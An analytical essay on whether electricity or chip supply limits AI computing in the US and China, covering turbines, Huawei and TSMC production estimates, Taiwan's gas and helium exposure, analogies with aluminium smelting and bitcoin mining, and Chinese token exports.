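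A data centre that runs entirely on turbines needs spare capacity, because faults and maintenance leave each turbine available for only 85% to 95% of the year. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre has ten 100-megawatt turbines, each available 90% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten will be working only about 35% of the time, so the owner needs several spares. This is why the IEA's estimate includes 30% to 70% extra capacity, although spare turbines don't help if the only gas pipeline fails.

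AI chips also change their power use faster than a turbine can adjust its output. In one case, a block of chips used for training went from drawing 6 megawatts to 30 in a quarter of a second. A turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output from a cold start, so the site needs batteries as well.

The IEA estimates that power from on-site gas turbines costs 18 to 22 cents per kilowatt-hour if the turbines are available 85% of the time. On the Carnegie figures, a company could pay up to about 17 cents for the life of a data centre in return for starting a year earlier, so on-site gas makes more sense as a temporary measure. One data centre in Tennessee started with more than 400 megawatts of turbines and cut back once it had a grid connection. In Europe, where gas costs more, the same approach would produce power at 19 to 30 cents.

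Waiting times for new turbines have reached five years or more, so a developer who has not already ordered one may get power no sooner than by joining the grid queue. The IEA expects on-site projects to cover only 6% to 13% of the growth in American data-centre capacity up to 2030, and the grid will have to supply most of the rest.

### Is the power gap decisive?

Li concedes in the *Global Times* that the United States leads in high-end chips and frontier models, but argues that it can't make full use of them because it is short of electricity. Li compares this to a wooden barrel, which holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. This is the complements formula in different words, and it is largely right about the American problem. Tian and Wen cite IEA estimates that transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years to build. The United States also imports many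 of its transformers, some of them from China.

Some Western analysts make a similar case. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued in December 2026 that leadership in AI depends on power plants and grids as well as computing, according to *U.S. AI Leadership Hinges on Grid Expansion as Power Costs Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026). Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt told Congress in 2025 that the United States quickly needed energy of every kind. Several of these sources have a stake in the argument. OpenAI wants faster permits for its own projects, and the *Global Times* has reason to play down the effect of American chip controls.

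Li cites a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that American grid operators will serve only about 28% of the more than 1,000 GW of data-centre connections that developers have requested. This statistic is weaker than it appears, because many of the requests are speculative and 28% would still be about 280 GW, more than five times the combined capacity of all existing American data centres.

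The main difficulty for the decisive-gap argument is that the United States, despite its worse electricity problem, added two and a half times as much data-centre capacity as China in 2025. By the IEA's count, American capacity of all kinds grew from 42 to 52 GW, while China's grew from 24 to 28 GW. The United States might have added more without power shortages, but the difference suggests that something other than electricity was holding China back. A shortage of chips best fits the evidence.

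China's reserve of power could become more useful if its supply of chips, domestic or imported, grows quickly. China can power new chips quickly, while American companies may still be waiting for electrical transformers. The IEA expects China to add 39 GW of data-centre capacity between 2025 and 2030, not far behind the 48 GW it expects in the United States.

China would need far more AI chips to use up that reserve. Raising the utilization of its thermal plants by one percentage point would generate another 130 TWh a year, or about 15 GW of continuous power. That is enough for 7.5 million chips at two kilowatts each, the figure for Abilene. Epoch AI's estimates imply that all the AI chips in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones, were equivalent to about two million H100s.

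## Who can make advanced AI chips

China has spare electricity for millions more AI chips, but its factories can't make nearly that many advanced ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia designs its chips but depends on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, so the United States can't produce an advanced AI chip alone.

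### From design to finished package

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has two large logic dies, which do the calculations, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold data and feed it to the logic dies.

Nvidia leads the first stage, design. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) puts its share of the AI GPU market at 88%, based on a 2024 source. That figure leaves out chips that aren't GPUs, such as Google's.

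The second stage is lithography, which prints the circuit pattern onto the silicon disc, or wafer. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines can print very fine patterns in one exposure. Chinese fabs have to use older deep-ultraviolet machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and creates more chances for error. According to Epoch AI, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best process in mass production. The TSMC process Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

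TSMC dominates the third stage, fabrication of the logic dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron lead the fourth, stacking memory dies to make HBM. TSMC also leads the fifth stage, packaging, in which a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring connects the memory to the logic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* estimates that the four biggest chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and that they still take 80% to 85% of it now that TSMC has expanded.

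High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13% to 14%. TSMC's logic dies are nevertheless the part of the supply chain that worries governments most. A supplier's share of the cost is a poor guide to how much damage it could do by stopping deliveries, because a package without a logic die is useless.

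### Why so few companies make them

A new fab costs tens of billions of dollars. TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona on at least six and possibly more than ten fabs, plus packaging plants and a research centre, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). If most of the money goes on fabs, each would cost very roughly $25 billion to $45 billion.

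Suppose a fab costs $30 billion and produces 30,000 wafers a month for five years. The building and machines then cost about $16,700 per wafer. If the fab has customers for only half of its capacity, that cost doubles to about $33,300. A newcomer therefore needs many orders as well as a lot of money, and most orders already go to TSMC.

Experience matters as much as volume. A speck of dust or a misaligned layer can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain a defect. A standard approximation is:

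share of working dies = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Huawei's main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen for illustration, only 14% of such dies would work, compared with 51% at 0.1 defects. Cutting defects by two-thirds would therefore give a manufacturer almost four times as many working dies from the same machines. For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei switched to dies of about 400 square millimetres, which Epoch AI thinks was probably to get more working dies per wafer. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 30% of these smaller dies would work.

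The chief executive of the Chinese memory maker CXMT said in November 2026 that fuller use of its three fabs had lowered fixed costs per unit and that better yields had cut manufacturing costs further (Zhang 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*).

Experience in making chips favours established companies, but it doesn't necessarily favour particular countries. The economists Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992 and found that costs fell by about 20% each time a company's cumulative output doubled. Companies learned about three times as much from their own production as from a rival's, whether the rival was foreign or domestic. Little of the learning carried over to the next generation of chips, which gave newcomers a chance to catch up. It is much less clear whether that is still true of logic chips, which take hundreds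 of steps to make and whose manufacturers are secretive.

Suppliers and skilled workers tie the industry to particular places. A fab needs engineers, spare parts and very pure chemicals at short notice, and the companies that provide them settle where they can serve several fabs. *Rebuilding the American edge* (Cheng, 2026) describes how hard it is to restore expertise in Arizona that the United States lost long ago.

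Taiwan's advantage in chipmaking comes more from economies of scale than from endowments in the textbook sense. Chipmaking uses a lot of electricity and Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, so endowment theory would hardly have predicted this advantage. Goldfarb and Trefler's model of national scale economies fits better, because much of the advantage comes from already having the industry.

### Estimates of Chinese output

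Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that China probably made 1% to 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and will make only 1% to 2% as many in 2026. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives the same ranges in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) and explains how it got them.

IFP converted every chip into equivalents of Nvidia's flagship B300. It expected American companies to produce 3.67 million B300-equivalents in 2025, while five estimates of Huawei's output by outside analysts ranged from 40,000 to 146,000. The analysts disagreed about whether Huawei's output would rise or fall in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected it to fall from 146,000 to 62,000 because of manufacturing bottlenecks, whereas Bloomberg expected it to rise from 95,000 to 160,000.

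These percentages count only Huawei's chips for China. An estimate by the research firm Bernstein suggests that all other Chinese designers add about half as much again, which would raise the top of the 2025 range to about 6%. Chips count as American if an American company designed them, so the US figure includes GPUs that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia.

*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations) gives two scenarios for Huawei's chip production. The median scenario is 400,000 chips in 2025 and a million in 2026, and the high scenario is double that in both years. Epoch AI's more recent model calculates how many chips Huawei can finish from the supply of memory available.

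| Source | Comparison | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Huawei and all American designers | 1–4% | 1–2% |
| McGuire, median scenario | Huawei and Nvidia | – | under 3% |
| McGuire, high scenario | Huawei and Nvidia | about 5% | about 4% |
| Epoch AI | Huawei and Nvidia | – | under 4%, at most 6% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese-made HBM only | Huawei and Nvidia | – | about 0.5% |

IFP and McGuire both argue against selling advanced American chips to China. Low Chinese output supports their argument because it implies that the sales would add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's chips. But Epoch AI's separate model gives a similar share.

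The forecasts made in 2025 seem to have underestimated how many chips Huawei could ship. McGuire's high scenario assumed 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei produced about that many. This is weak evidence of Chinese manufacturing ability, though, because many of the parts were foreign. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. In every teardown of a Huawei AI chip that IFP knew of, the logic dies came from TSMC and the memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

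Huawei still relies on foreign parts in 2026. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips, of which 750,000 will use slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 510,000 will use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. The last figure may be too high, because Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

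Researchers disagree more about China's logic dies. IFP cites reports that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips are usable, compared with a likely 60% to 80% for Blackwell, and calculates that the United States and its partners have 170 to 180 times China's effective capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is far more optimistic, estimating that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Huawei's dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. As long as memory is the bottleneck, the number of finished chips depends little on which estimate is right.

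### The Chinese case that the gap is closing

The Chinese argument relies mostly on domestic sales and the performance of whole computing systems. Figures from the market research firm IDC, which Zhang cites in the *Global Times*, show Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips falling to 34% in the first half of 2026. Huawei had 28%, with 572,000 chips, and four other Chinese designers together had 19%.

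These are shares of chips sold, and Huawei's chips are much weaker. Zhang also cites a Chinese think tank's estimate that China accounted for 6% of the world's supply of AI chips in the first half of 2026 and the United States for 94%, apparently by value. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as the Ascend 950DT, assuming the Huawei chip costs $20,000. If that ratio held for all Chinese and American chips, 6% of the value would be about 2% of the computing power. So the Chinese figures broadly agree with the American ones.

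The Sugon 8000, the 100,000-chip cluster in Zhengzhou, is the main example of what Chinese companies can build with domestic chips. It opened in July 2026, after Sugon started up a 60,000-chip cluster at the same site in April (Ma 2026, *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips*). Li reports that the hall covers only about 2,000 square metres and that the equipment sits in liquid that cools it.

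The number of processors is a poor measure of the cluster's computing power. Its 100,000 processors would equal about 59,000 H100s if each matched the average Huawei chip in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate. xAI's Colossus already had 200,000 H100s and H200s in June 2025, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Zhang describes the Sugon chips as Chinese-designed, which does not establish who fabricated them or where their memory came from.

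China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) argues that the competition has moved from single chips to large systems. The argument has some merit. Huawei plans to join 8,192 chips in one high-speed system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive. But data travelling between distant chips in the Huawei system must share crowded links, so performance depends heavily on the task and the software. Huawei's earlier 384-chip system also draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, although China has electricity to spare.

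In September 2026, Huawei also said that its Ascend 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (2026). McGuire and IFP used the old date when they forecast that Huawei couldn't match Nvidia's H200 before the end of 2027, so their forecast may prove too pessimistic about Huawei. Huawei plans to unveil its own HBM design, with data connections twice as dense as those of the Korean chips now in mass production, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). We can't infer from either announcement how many chips Huawei will be able to make.

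Epoch AI expects China to catch up quickly in memory by 2028 but lose much of the benefit because its logic dies will fall further behind. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 it expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times and Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, for a total gap of about 100 times. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory in 2030, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia will make in 2028.

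### What subsidies have bought

TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020. By July 2026 the first fab was increasing production of 4-nanometre chips and contributing to profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). (Process names such as "4-nanometre" now label successive generations and don't measure anything on the chip.) AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) counts only chips for Apple, which are mostly for phones and other small devices. A large AI die uses several times as much silicon, so the same factory would make far fewer AI dies.

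TSMC's second Arizona fab should reach volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That is nearly five years after TSMC began making such chips in volume in Taiwan, at the end of 2022. The fifth fab, where construction started on 4 December 2026, has no public production date. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, will own all of these US fabs.

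Direct subsidies paid for only a small part of TSMC's expansion in Arizona. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing, and TSMC's share was $6.6 billion in grants, about 10% of the $65 billion it then planned to spend. A tax credit for chip plants, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025, could be worth much more. It is hard to tell how much TSMC would have built without the subsidies, because its American customers and the threat of tariffs also gave it reasons to expand there.

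Europe and Japan have made less progress in advanced chips. The European Chips Act aimed for 20% of the world chip market by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that Europe's share was on course for 11.7%, up from 9.8% in 2022. Intel cancelled plans for a large subsidised plant in Magdeburg, Germany, in 2025. Japan subsidised a TSMC fab in Kumamoto that started mass production at the end of 2024, within three years of starting construction, but it makes older kinds of chips. Rapidus, a new Japanese company with heavy state backing, was aiming to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027.

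China has spent the most on its chip industry. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count more than $150 billion of state support since 2014, plus a package worth up to $47.5 billion in 2024. The results are uneven. China now has a large memory company, CXMT, whose quarterly revenue rose about sevenfold in a year, partly because a shortage pushed up memory prices. SMIC can make advanced logic dies, but at half the density of TSMC's. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Spending has increased capacity fastest where Chinese companies could also buy the machines they needed, and foreign export controls have limited which machines they can buy.

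### Taiwan's imported gas and helium

Fabs run day and night, and even a brief power cut can ruin the wafers inside. TSMC uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. Taiwan imports about 95% of its energy, and it became more dependent on liquefied natural gas when it closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. Gas generates between 40% and 50% of the island's electricity, but the law requires importers to store only enough for about 11 days. In a blockade, some users would have to go without power after roughly that long, but TSMC could operate for longer because coal stocks last longer and the government could ration other users to keep the fabs running.

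About 30% of Taiwan's natural gas has come from Qatar, by ship through the Strait of Hormuz. Losing that supply would remove the fuel for roughly 12% to 15% of Taiwan's electricity until other suppliers could replace it. Qatar also produces about a third of the world's helium, which it separates from the same gas. Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and find leaks in their equipment, and they can't keep large reserves because liquid helium slowly boils away in storage.

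The 2026 war in the Gulf put Taiwan's supplies of fuel and helium at risk at the same time. Epoch AI still expects Nvidia's output to rise from 4.5 million chips in 2025 to 5.9 million in 2026, which would be hard to achieve if Taiwan's fabs had stopped for long. The Arizona fabs are less exposed because the United States exports gas and produces more helium than any other country. But their AI chips will still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and most of that comes from South Korea, which also imports nearly all of its gas.

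## The record of trade in goods and services made from electricity

Taiwan and South Korea built their chip industries on imported fuel. Aluminium companies instead shipped raw material across oceans to smelt it where electricity was cheap. Bitcoin miners later moved their computers to places with cheap power, and several Chinese cities now hope to attract AI computing in the same way. Cheap power attracted both smelters and miners, but the host country's earnings depended mostly on who owned the power stations and the plants that used the electricity.

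### Aluminium as exported electricity

A smelter makes aluminium by running a strong current through a molten bath that contains alumina, which is refined from bauxite ore. Each tonne takes about 14,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, more than an average American home uses in a year. Economists call the energy used to make a traded product its embodied energy.

Iceland has no bauxite and no power cable to another country, but it exports electricity in the form of aluminium. Its three smelters turn imported alumina into roughly 850,000 tonnes of the metal a year, nearly all of it for export. This takes about 12 terawatt-hours, which is more than 60% of the country's electricity and about 30,000 kilowatt-hours per Icelander.

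Most smelters in Norway and Canada also run on hydropower. Bahrain opened its first smelter in 1971 to use gas it could not easily export, and by 2025 the Gulf states made about 6 million tonnes of aluminium a year, around 8% of the world total. Companies left places where power became expensive. Japan had one of the world's largest aluminium industries until the oil crises of the 1970s raised the cost of its oil-fired electricity. Within about ten years, nearly all of its smelters had closed.

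China, the big exception, makes nearly 60% of the world's aluminium, much of it with coal power that costs more than Icelandic hydropower or Gulf gas. Chinese producers made up for the higher cost of power with a huge home market, cheap finance and low construction costs.

| Host | Who owns the power supply | Who owns the smelters | Host's main income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | Mostly the state | Foreign companies | Power sales, wages |
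| Norway | Mostly public bodies | Norsk Hydro (about a third state-owned) and Alcoa | Hydropower taxes, power sales, dividends |
| Quebec | The province and Rio Tinto | Mostly foreign companies | Power sales, wages, water charges |
| UAE and Bahrain | State companies and the smelters | Mostly the state | Smelter profits |

Iceland's smelters directly employ about 1,500 to 2,000 people, less than 1% of the workforce. They have been an unreliable source of corporate tax. Alcoa's Fjarðaál smelter, which opened in 2007, paid none in its early years because interest on loans from other Alcoa companies cancelled out its taxable profit. The state has done better as the owner of Landsvirkjun, which sells the smelters most of their power and in recent years has paid the treasury well over $100 million a year in dividends.

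Since 1997 Norway has charged a special tax on the extra profit that hydropower stations make because of their favourable sites. The effective rate is now 45%, on top of the ordinary company tax of 22%. In Quebec, Rio Tinto generates most of the electricity it uses at dams built by its predecessor Alcan, so the company keeps much of the benefit of cheap power. Smelters that buy from the provincial utility, Hydro-Québec, have had contracts that tie the price of power to the price of aluminium, so the province shares in their gains and losses.

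### What the econometric studies found

Individual industries can mislead, because people remember Iceland and forget the countries with cheap power and no smelters. Gerlagh, Mathys and Michielsen, in *Energy Abundance, Trade and Specialization*, looked for the general pattern in 14 rich countries and 10 broad sectors between 1970 and 1997. In simplified form, they estimated:

log of employment = β × (country's energy abundance × sector's energy intensity) + controls

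The controls remove anything that affects all sectors in a country or one sector in all countries in a given year. The remaining variation shows whether energy-intensive sectors in particular are larger in energy-abundant countries. Gerlagh and colleagues scale energy abundance and energy intensity so that a typical abundant country or intensive sector scores +1 and a typical scarce or non-intensive one scores −1.

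They found that energy-abundant countries had 7% to 10% more employment in energy-intensive sectors than otherwise comparable countries, and 13% to 17% higher net exports relative to the sector's value added. Energy-scarce countries fall short by a similar amount, so the employment gap in these sectors between a typical energy-abundant country and a typical energy-scarce one is about 17% to 23%.

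Cause and effect could run the other way, because a country with many smelters has a reason to build more power stations. Gerlagh and colleagues therefore measured abundance in two ways. The first was energy production per person ten years earlier, which would overstate the effect of abundance if industry led countries to produce more energy. The second was a country's energy production divided by its energy use. Large energy-using industries lower this ratio, so it would understate the effect. The second measure gave smaller effects, as expected, but they were still clearly above zero.

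Sato and Dechezlepretre (2015), in *Asymmetric industrial energy prices and international trade*, found much smaller effects. They studied trade between 42 countries in 62 sectors from 1996 to 2011. A 10% wider gap in energy prices between two countries raised imports by 0.2%, so even doubling the gap would raise them by 2% or less. The effect was larger in energy-intensive sectors, but even there changes in the price gap explained less than 0.01% of the variation in trade.

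These results are compatible because Gerlagh and colleagues mostly compared countries whose energy supplies had differed for decades, while Sato and Dechezlepretre measured short-run responses. The owner of a forty-year-old smelter doesn't move it after one winter of high energy prices, but may build the next smelter in another country.

The American shale gas boom falls between the two, because it opened a large price gap within a few years and the gap lasted. Arezki, Fetzer and Pisch estimate in *On the comparative advantage of U.S. manufacturing* that American manufacturing exports grew by about 10% because of their energy intensity. A summary of the paper reports that in chemicals, each extra dollar in the gas price gap with Europe raised exports by 1.6% and investment by 3.3%, but employment by only 0.6%. The gap reached nearly $10, which implies a rise in chemical exports of about 16%.

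These percentages should not be applied directly to AI, because Gerlagh and colleagues define energy intensity as energy use per worker. A data centre would rank near the top on that measure, even though electricity is a small part of its costs.

### China's bitcoin ban

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no central institution runs. Companies called miners operate specialised machines that guess numbers to solve a puzzle. About every ten minutes a guess succeeds, and the miner that made it receives new bitcoins. A miner's expected income depends only on its share of all the guessing. Every two weeks or so the network adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle to keep that pace, so if half the miners switch off, the rest soon earn about twice as much each.

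In April 2021 China had about 46% of the world's bitcoin mining, the United States 17% and Kazakhstan 8%, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which tracks miners through their internet addresses. In May the Chinese government announced a crackdown, citing financial risk and energy targets, and within weeks the main mining provinces had ordered miners to shut down. Electricity had not become more expensive in Sichuan or cheaper in Texas, so the ban is close to a natural experiment in where an electricity-intensive industry goes when it has to move.

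The Bitcoin network's total computing power fell by about half between mid-May and early July 2021. Cambridge estimated the American share in August at 35% and Kazakhstan's at 18%. Most of the increase in these shares came from the fall in the total, not from the rapid migration that many people inferred. If China's 46% had disappeared and no miners had moved, the American share would still have risen to 31% and Kazakhstan's to 15%.

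Mining actually moved in the following months. By January 2022 the network had passed its earlier peak and the United States had 38% of it, so American mining had more than doubled in nine months. China's measured share, which had dropped to zero in July, was back at about 21%. Some miners had evidently stayed and hidden their locations, so the July figure was too low.

Kazakhstan had cheap coal power and a border with Xinjiang, one of the main mining regions, but it had little electricity to spare. Demand grew by about 8% in 2021, several times the usual rate, and parts of the country had power cuts that autumn. The government limited new mining, and in late January 2022 the grid operator temporarily disconnected the miners. A tax of one tenge per kilowatt-hour, about a quarter of a US cent, took effect that month, and the government later raised it for miners who used cheap power. By then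 Kazakhstan's share of mining was falling.

Other governments also restricted mining when electricity was short. Iran suspended even licensed mining for four months in 2021, and Kosovo banned it during an energy crisis the next winter. Iceland's national power company, Landsvirkjun, turned away new miners when the country's reservoirs ran low. Bhutan's state investment company instead bought mining machines and ran them on the country's hydropower, so the state received the bitcoins as well as the payment for electricity.

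Cryptocurrency mining follows cheap power more closely than AI does because it needs little else. A miner has no customers to reassure, holds no confidential data and can tolerate a slow internet connection. The machines can stop for an hour when the grid is short of power and lose only that hour's income. Electricity is also the largest running cost, and old machines are profitable only where it is very cheap. Even so, the biggest share of the displaced industry went to the United States, which had available power but not the world's lowest prices. Miners still needed investors, buildings and some confidence that the government would not disconnect them.

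### Chinese token exports

In April 2026, the port city of Shantou completed a token export trial, in which users in Southeast Asia sent requests to AI models running in the city, according to People's Daily Online's *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (2026). Shantou has an undersea cable station with a fast route to Singapore and offshore wind farms nearby.

Most of the evidence on volume comes from OpenRouter, an American marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one connection. Zheng's *Why China's Electricity Never Leaves, But Its AI Value Does Through Tokens* (2026) reports that Chinese models overtook American ones there for the first time in one week of February 2026, with 4.12 trillion tokens against 2.94 trillion. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the week to 22 November, Chinese models processed 111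 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, 27 times as many as in the February week.

The national totals are incomplete. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that, in one week in October, Chinese models accounted for 87 trillion of 172 trillion tokens and American models for 19 trillion. The other 66 trillion are counted in neither group, probably because the count by nationality covers only the most popular models.

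Tokens also differ widely in price. Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of its customers' spending, according to Fortune (2026), so its average token sold for about seven times as much as everyone else's. The investment firm Menlo Ventures found a similar pattern when it surveyed nearly 400 AI managers at American companies. Chinese models received 89% of the companies' spending on open models, whose weights anyone can download. But open models accounted for only 4% of the companies' model spending, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), so Chinese open models received about 3.6% of the total.

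Most of the buyers are outside China. Liao, in *China AI System #4*, cites an OpenRouter study in which American accounts bought 47% of all tokens on the platform, European accounts 21%, Singaporean accounts 9% and Chinese accounts 6%. These shares cover every model on OpenRouter, not just Chinese ones, and are based on billing location, so a company in Jakarta that pays through a Singapore office counts as Singaporean.

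### Where the tokens are made

Chinese models can run outside China. Anyone with the hardware can download an open model and sell access to it, usually without paying the developer. Liao notes that Amazon offered DeepSeek's R1 model from data centres in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon. Amazon's customers there use a Chinese model but pay an American company, which buys American electricity.

Weijin (2026), in *Chinese Token Export*, calls this model export and argues that it accounted for much of the apparent boom in early 2026. Token export in the strict sense requires a company in China to pay for the computing and receive the foreign revenue. Some companies do this, such as MiniMax, which earned more than 70% of its revenue abroad. But even when a Chinese company is the only seller, the servers may be outside China. Xiaomi, for example, ran some of its own in Singapore and the Netherlands. Public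 data don't show how many tokens were produced with electricity generated in China.

OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from Chinese developers, so total sales abroad could be much larger, but they would still be small beside domestic use. *'Token economy' emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China used more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March. *China rolls out 'token factories' to drive AI economy* (Beijing Review, 2026) reports that the official figure was over 500 trillion a day by June. All the Chinese-model tokens on OpenRouter in that November week equal about 3% of a week's use in China at the June rate.

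### The token factory policy

In March 2026 the Chinese government adopted an official word for token, *ciyuan*, as a standard unit for measuring and billing AI services. Beijing's city government followed in September with an action plan for 2026 to 2028 that promotes "token factories", data centres that run models and charge by the token instead of renting out chips. The plan would grade them on throughput, response speed, energy overhead and how often they can reuse earlier calculations. Inner Mongolia has opened a token trading platform, and Anhui encourages banks to make "token loans".

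So far the token factories are small. Beijing's first can produce 1.4 trillion tokens a day, about 0.3% of national use in June. Changzhou, in eastern China, plans one that would run on clean power and produce 60 trillion tokens a year, according to Shen (2026), in *Changzhou says it is building China's first city-level green token factory*. At June's rate, the whole country uses that many in under three hours.

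Guangxi, on the Vietnamese border, aims most directly at exports. A local company, Runjian, launched a token factory in July and signed agreements with partners in Indonesia and Malaysia. China Economic Net's *Can China's "token factories" ease Southeast Asia's compute squeeze?* (2026) reports that the service appeals to buyers because they avoid building a data centre and waiting for scarce chips. Buyers usually ask first where their data will go. In response, Runjian offers a dedicated cross-border line and, if the customer wants it, equipment on the customer's premises. It is also developing encryption. Buying tokens does not give Southeast Asian countries new capacity or trained staff, and an Indonesian planning official asked that partnerships with China include training.

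### Why Chinese tokens are cheap

In spring 2026, MiniMax and Zhipu charged $0.30 per million input tokens for models that competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $5. Cheap electricity may explain little of this 94% gap. An industry source in Zheng's article says that chips still account for most of the cost of a token. Zheng also reports a broker's estimate that power makes up 60% to 70% of the operating costs of large models, but operating costs usually exclude the purchase of the chips. If electricity were a tenth of the full cost, free power would lower the price by only 10%.

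The American hosts are a better test because they sell the same Chinese models on the same marketplace while paying American power prices. They could hardly keep doing this if the low prices depended on Chinese electricity.

Efficient models explain more of the gap. Many Chinese developers use a design that activates only part of the model for each token, which reduces the computing required. A technician quoted in Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) says that DeepSeek's V4 series needs 27% as much computing power as the previous generation. That could justify a price cut of more than 70%. DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro by 75% in May, but V4-Pro was already on sale, so the new design can't be the whole reason.

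Competition probably accounts for much of the rest. Xiaomi followed DeepSeek with cuts of up to 99%, and costs could not plausibly have fallen that much in a few weeks. Weijin regards the discounts and free offers of early 2026 as marketing expenses. Chinese companies made these offers even though they were short of chips. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) explains that higher prices would ration scarce computing power and protect margins, while lower prices would win customers. Anthropic's prices also include a margin for better models, so part of the gap reflects what American developers can charge rather than Chinese costs.

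One industry insider told the Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity. The article's lowest price, 0.02 yuan per million tokens, is similar to what DeepSeek charges for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and can reuse with very little computing. That price is therefore weak evidence of the cost of producing new text.

### What a kilowatt-hour sells for

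Suppose a power company sells electricity at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour to a smelter, a bitcoin miner and an AI data centre. The prices of the three products vary a lot, so the figures that follow are only illustrative.

- Aluminium: at $2,800 a tonne and 14,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne, each kilowatt-hour becomes 20 cents' worth of metal.
- Bitcoin: the network issues about 450 new bitcoins a day. At $80,000 each they are worth $36 million. If all miners together draw 20 gigawatts, they use 480 million kilowatt-hours a day and earn 7.5 cents for each.
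- AI compute: an H100 that uses 1.1 kilowatt-hours in an hour and rents for $2.40, the price Newkirk and colleagues assumed, earns $2.18 per kilowatt-hour.

| Product | Sales value per kWh | Power supplier's share at 4 cents | Yearly sales from one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | $0.20 | 20% | $1.75 billion |
| Bitcoin | $0.075 | 53% | $0.66 billion |
| AI compute | $2.18 | 1.8% | $19 billion |

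AI compute sells for about eleven times as much per kilowatt-hour as aluminium, but the power company receives the same $350 million a year for its gigawatt in all three cases. The rest of the revenue isn't all profit, because the smelter has to buy nearly two tonnes of alumina for each tonne of metal and the data centre has to pay for its chips. Those payments mostly go abroad, so a country that only sells power doesn't become much richer by replacing a smelter with a data centre.

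The supplier could charge more, though. At 8 cents, the miner would lose money on every kilowatt-hour and switch off. The smelter would lose another fifth of its revenue and might well close, while the data centre would lose less than 2%. The Carnegie figures implied that a company could pay about 17 cents to start a year earlier. At that price, the supplier would receive nearly 8% of the data centre's sales, or about $1.5 billion a year from the same gigawatt.

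### Where the analogies fail

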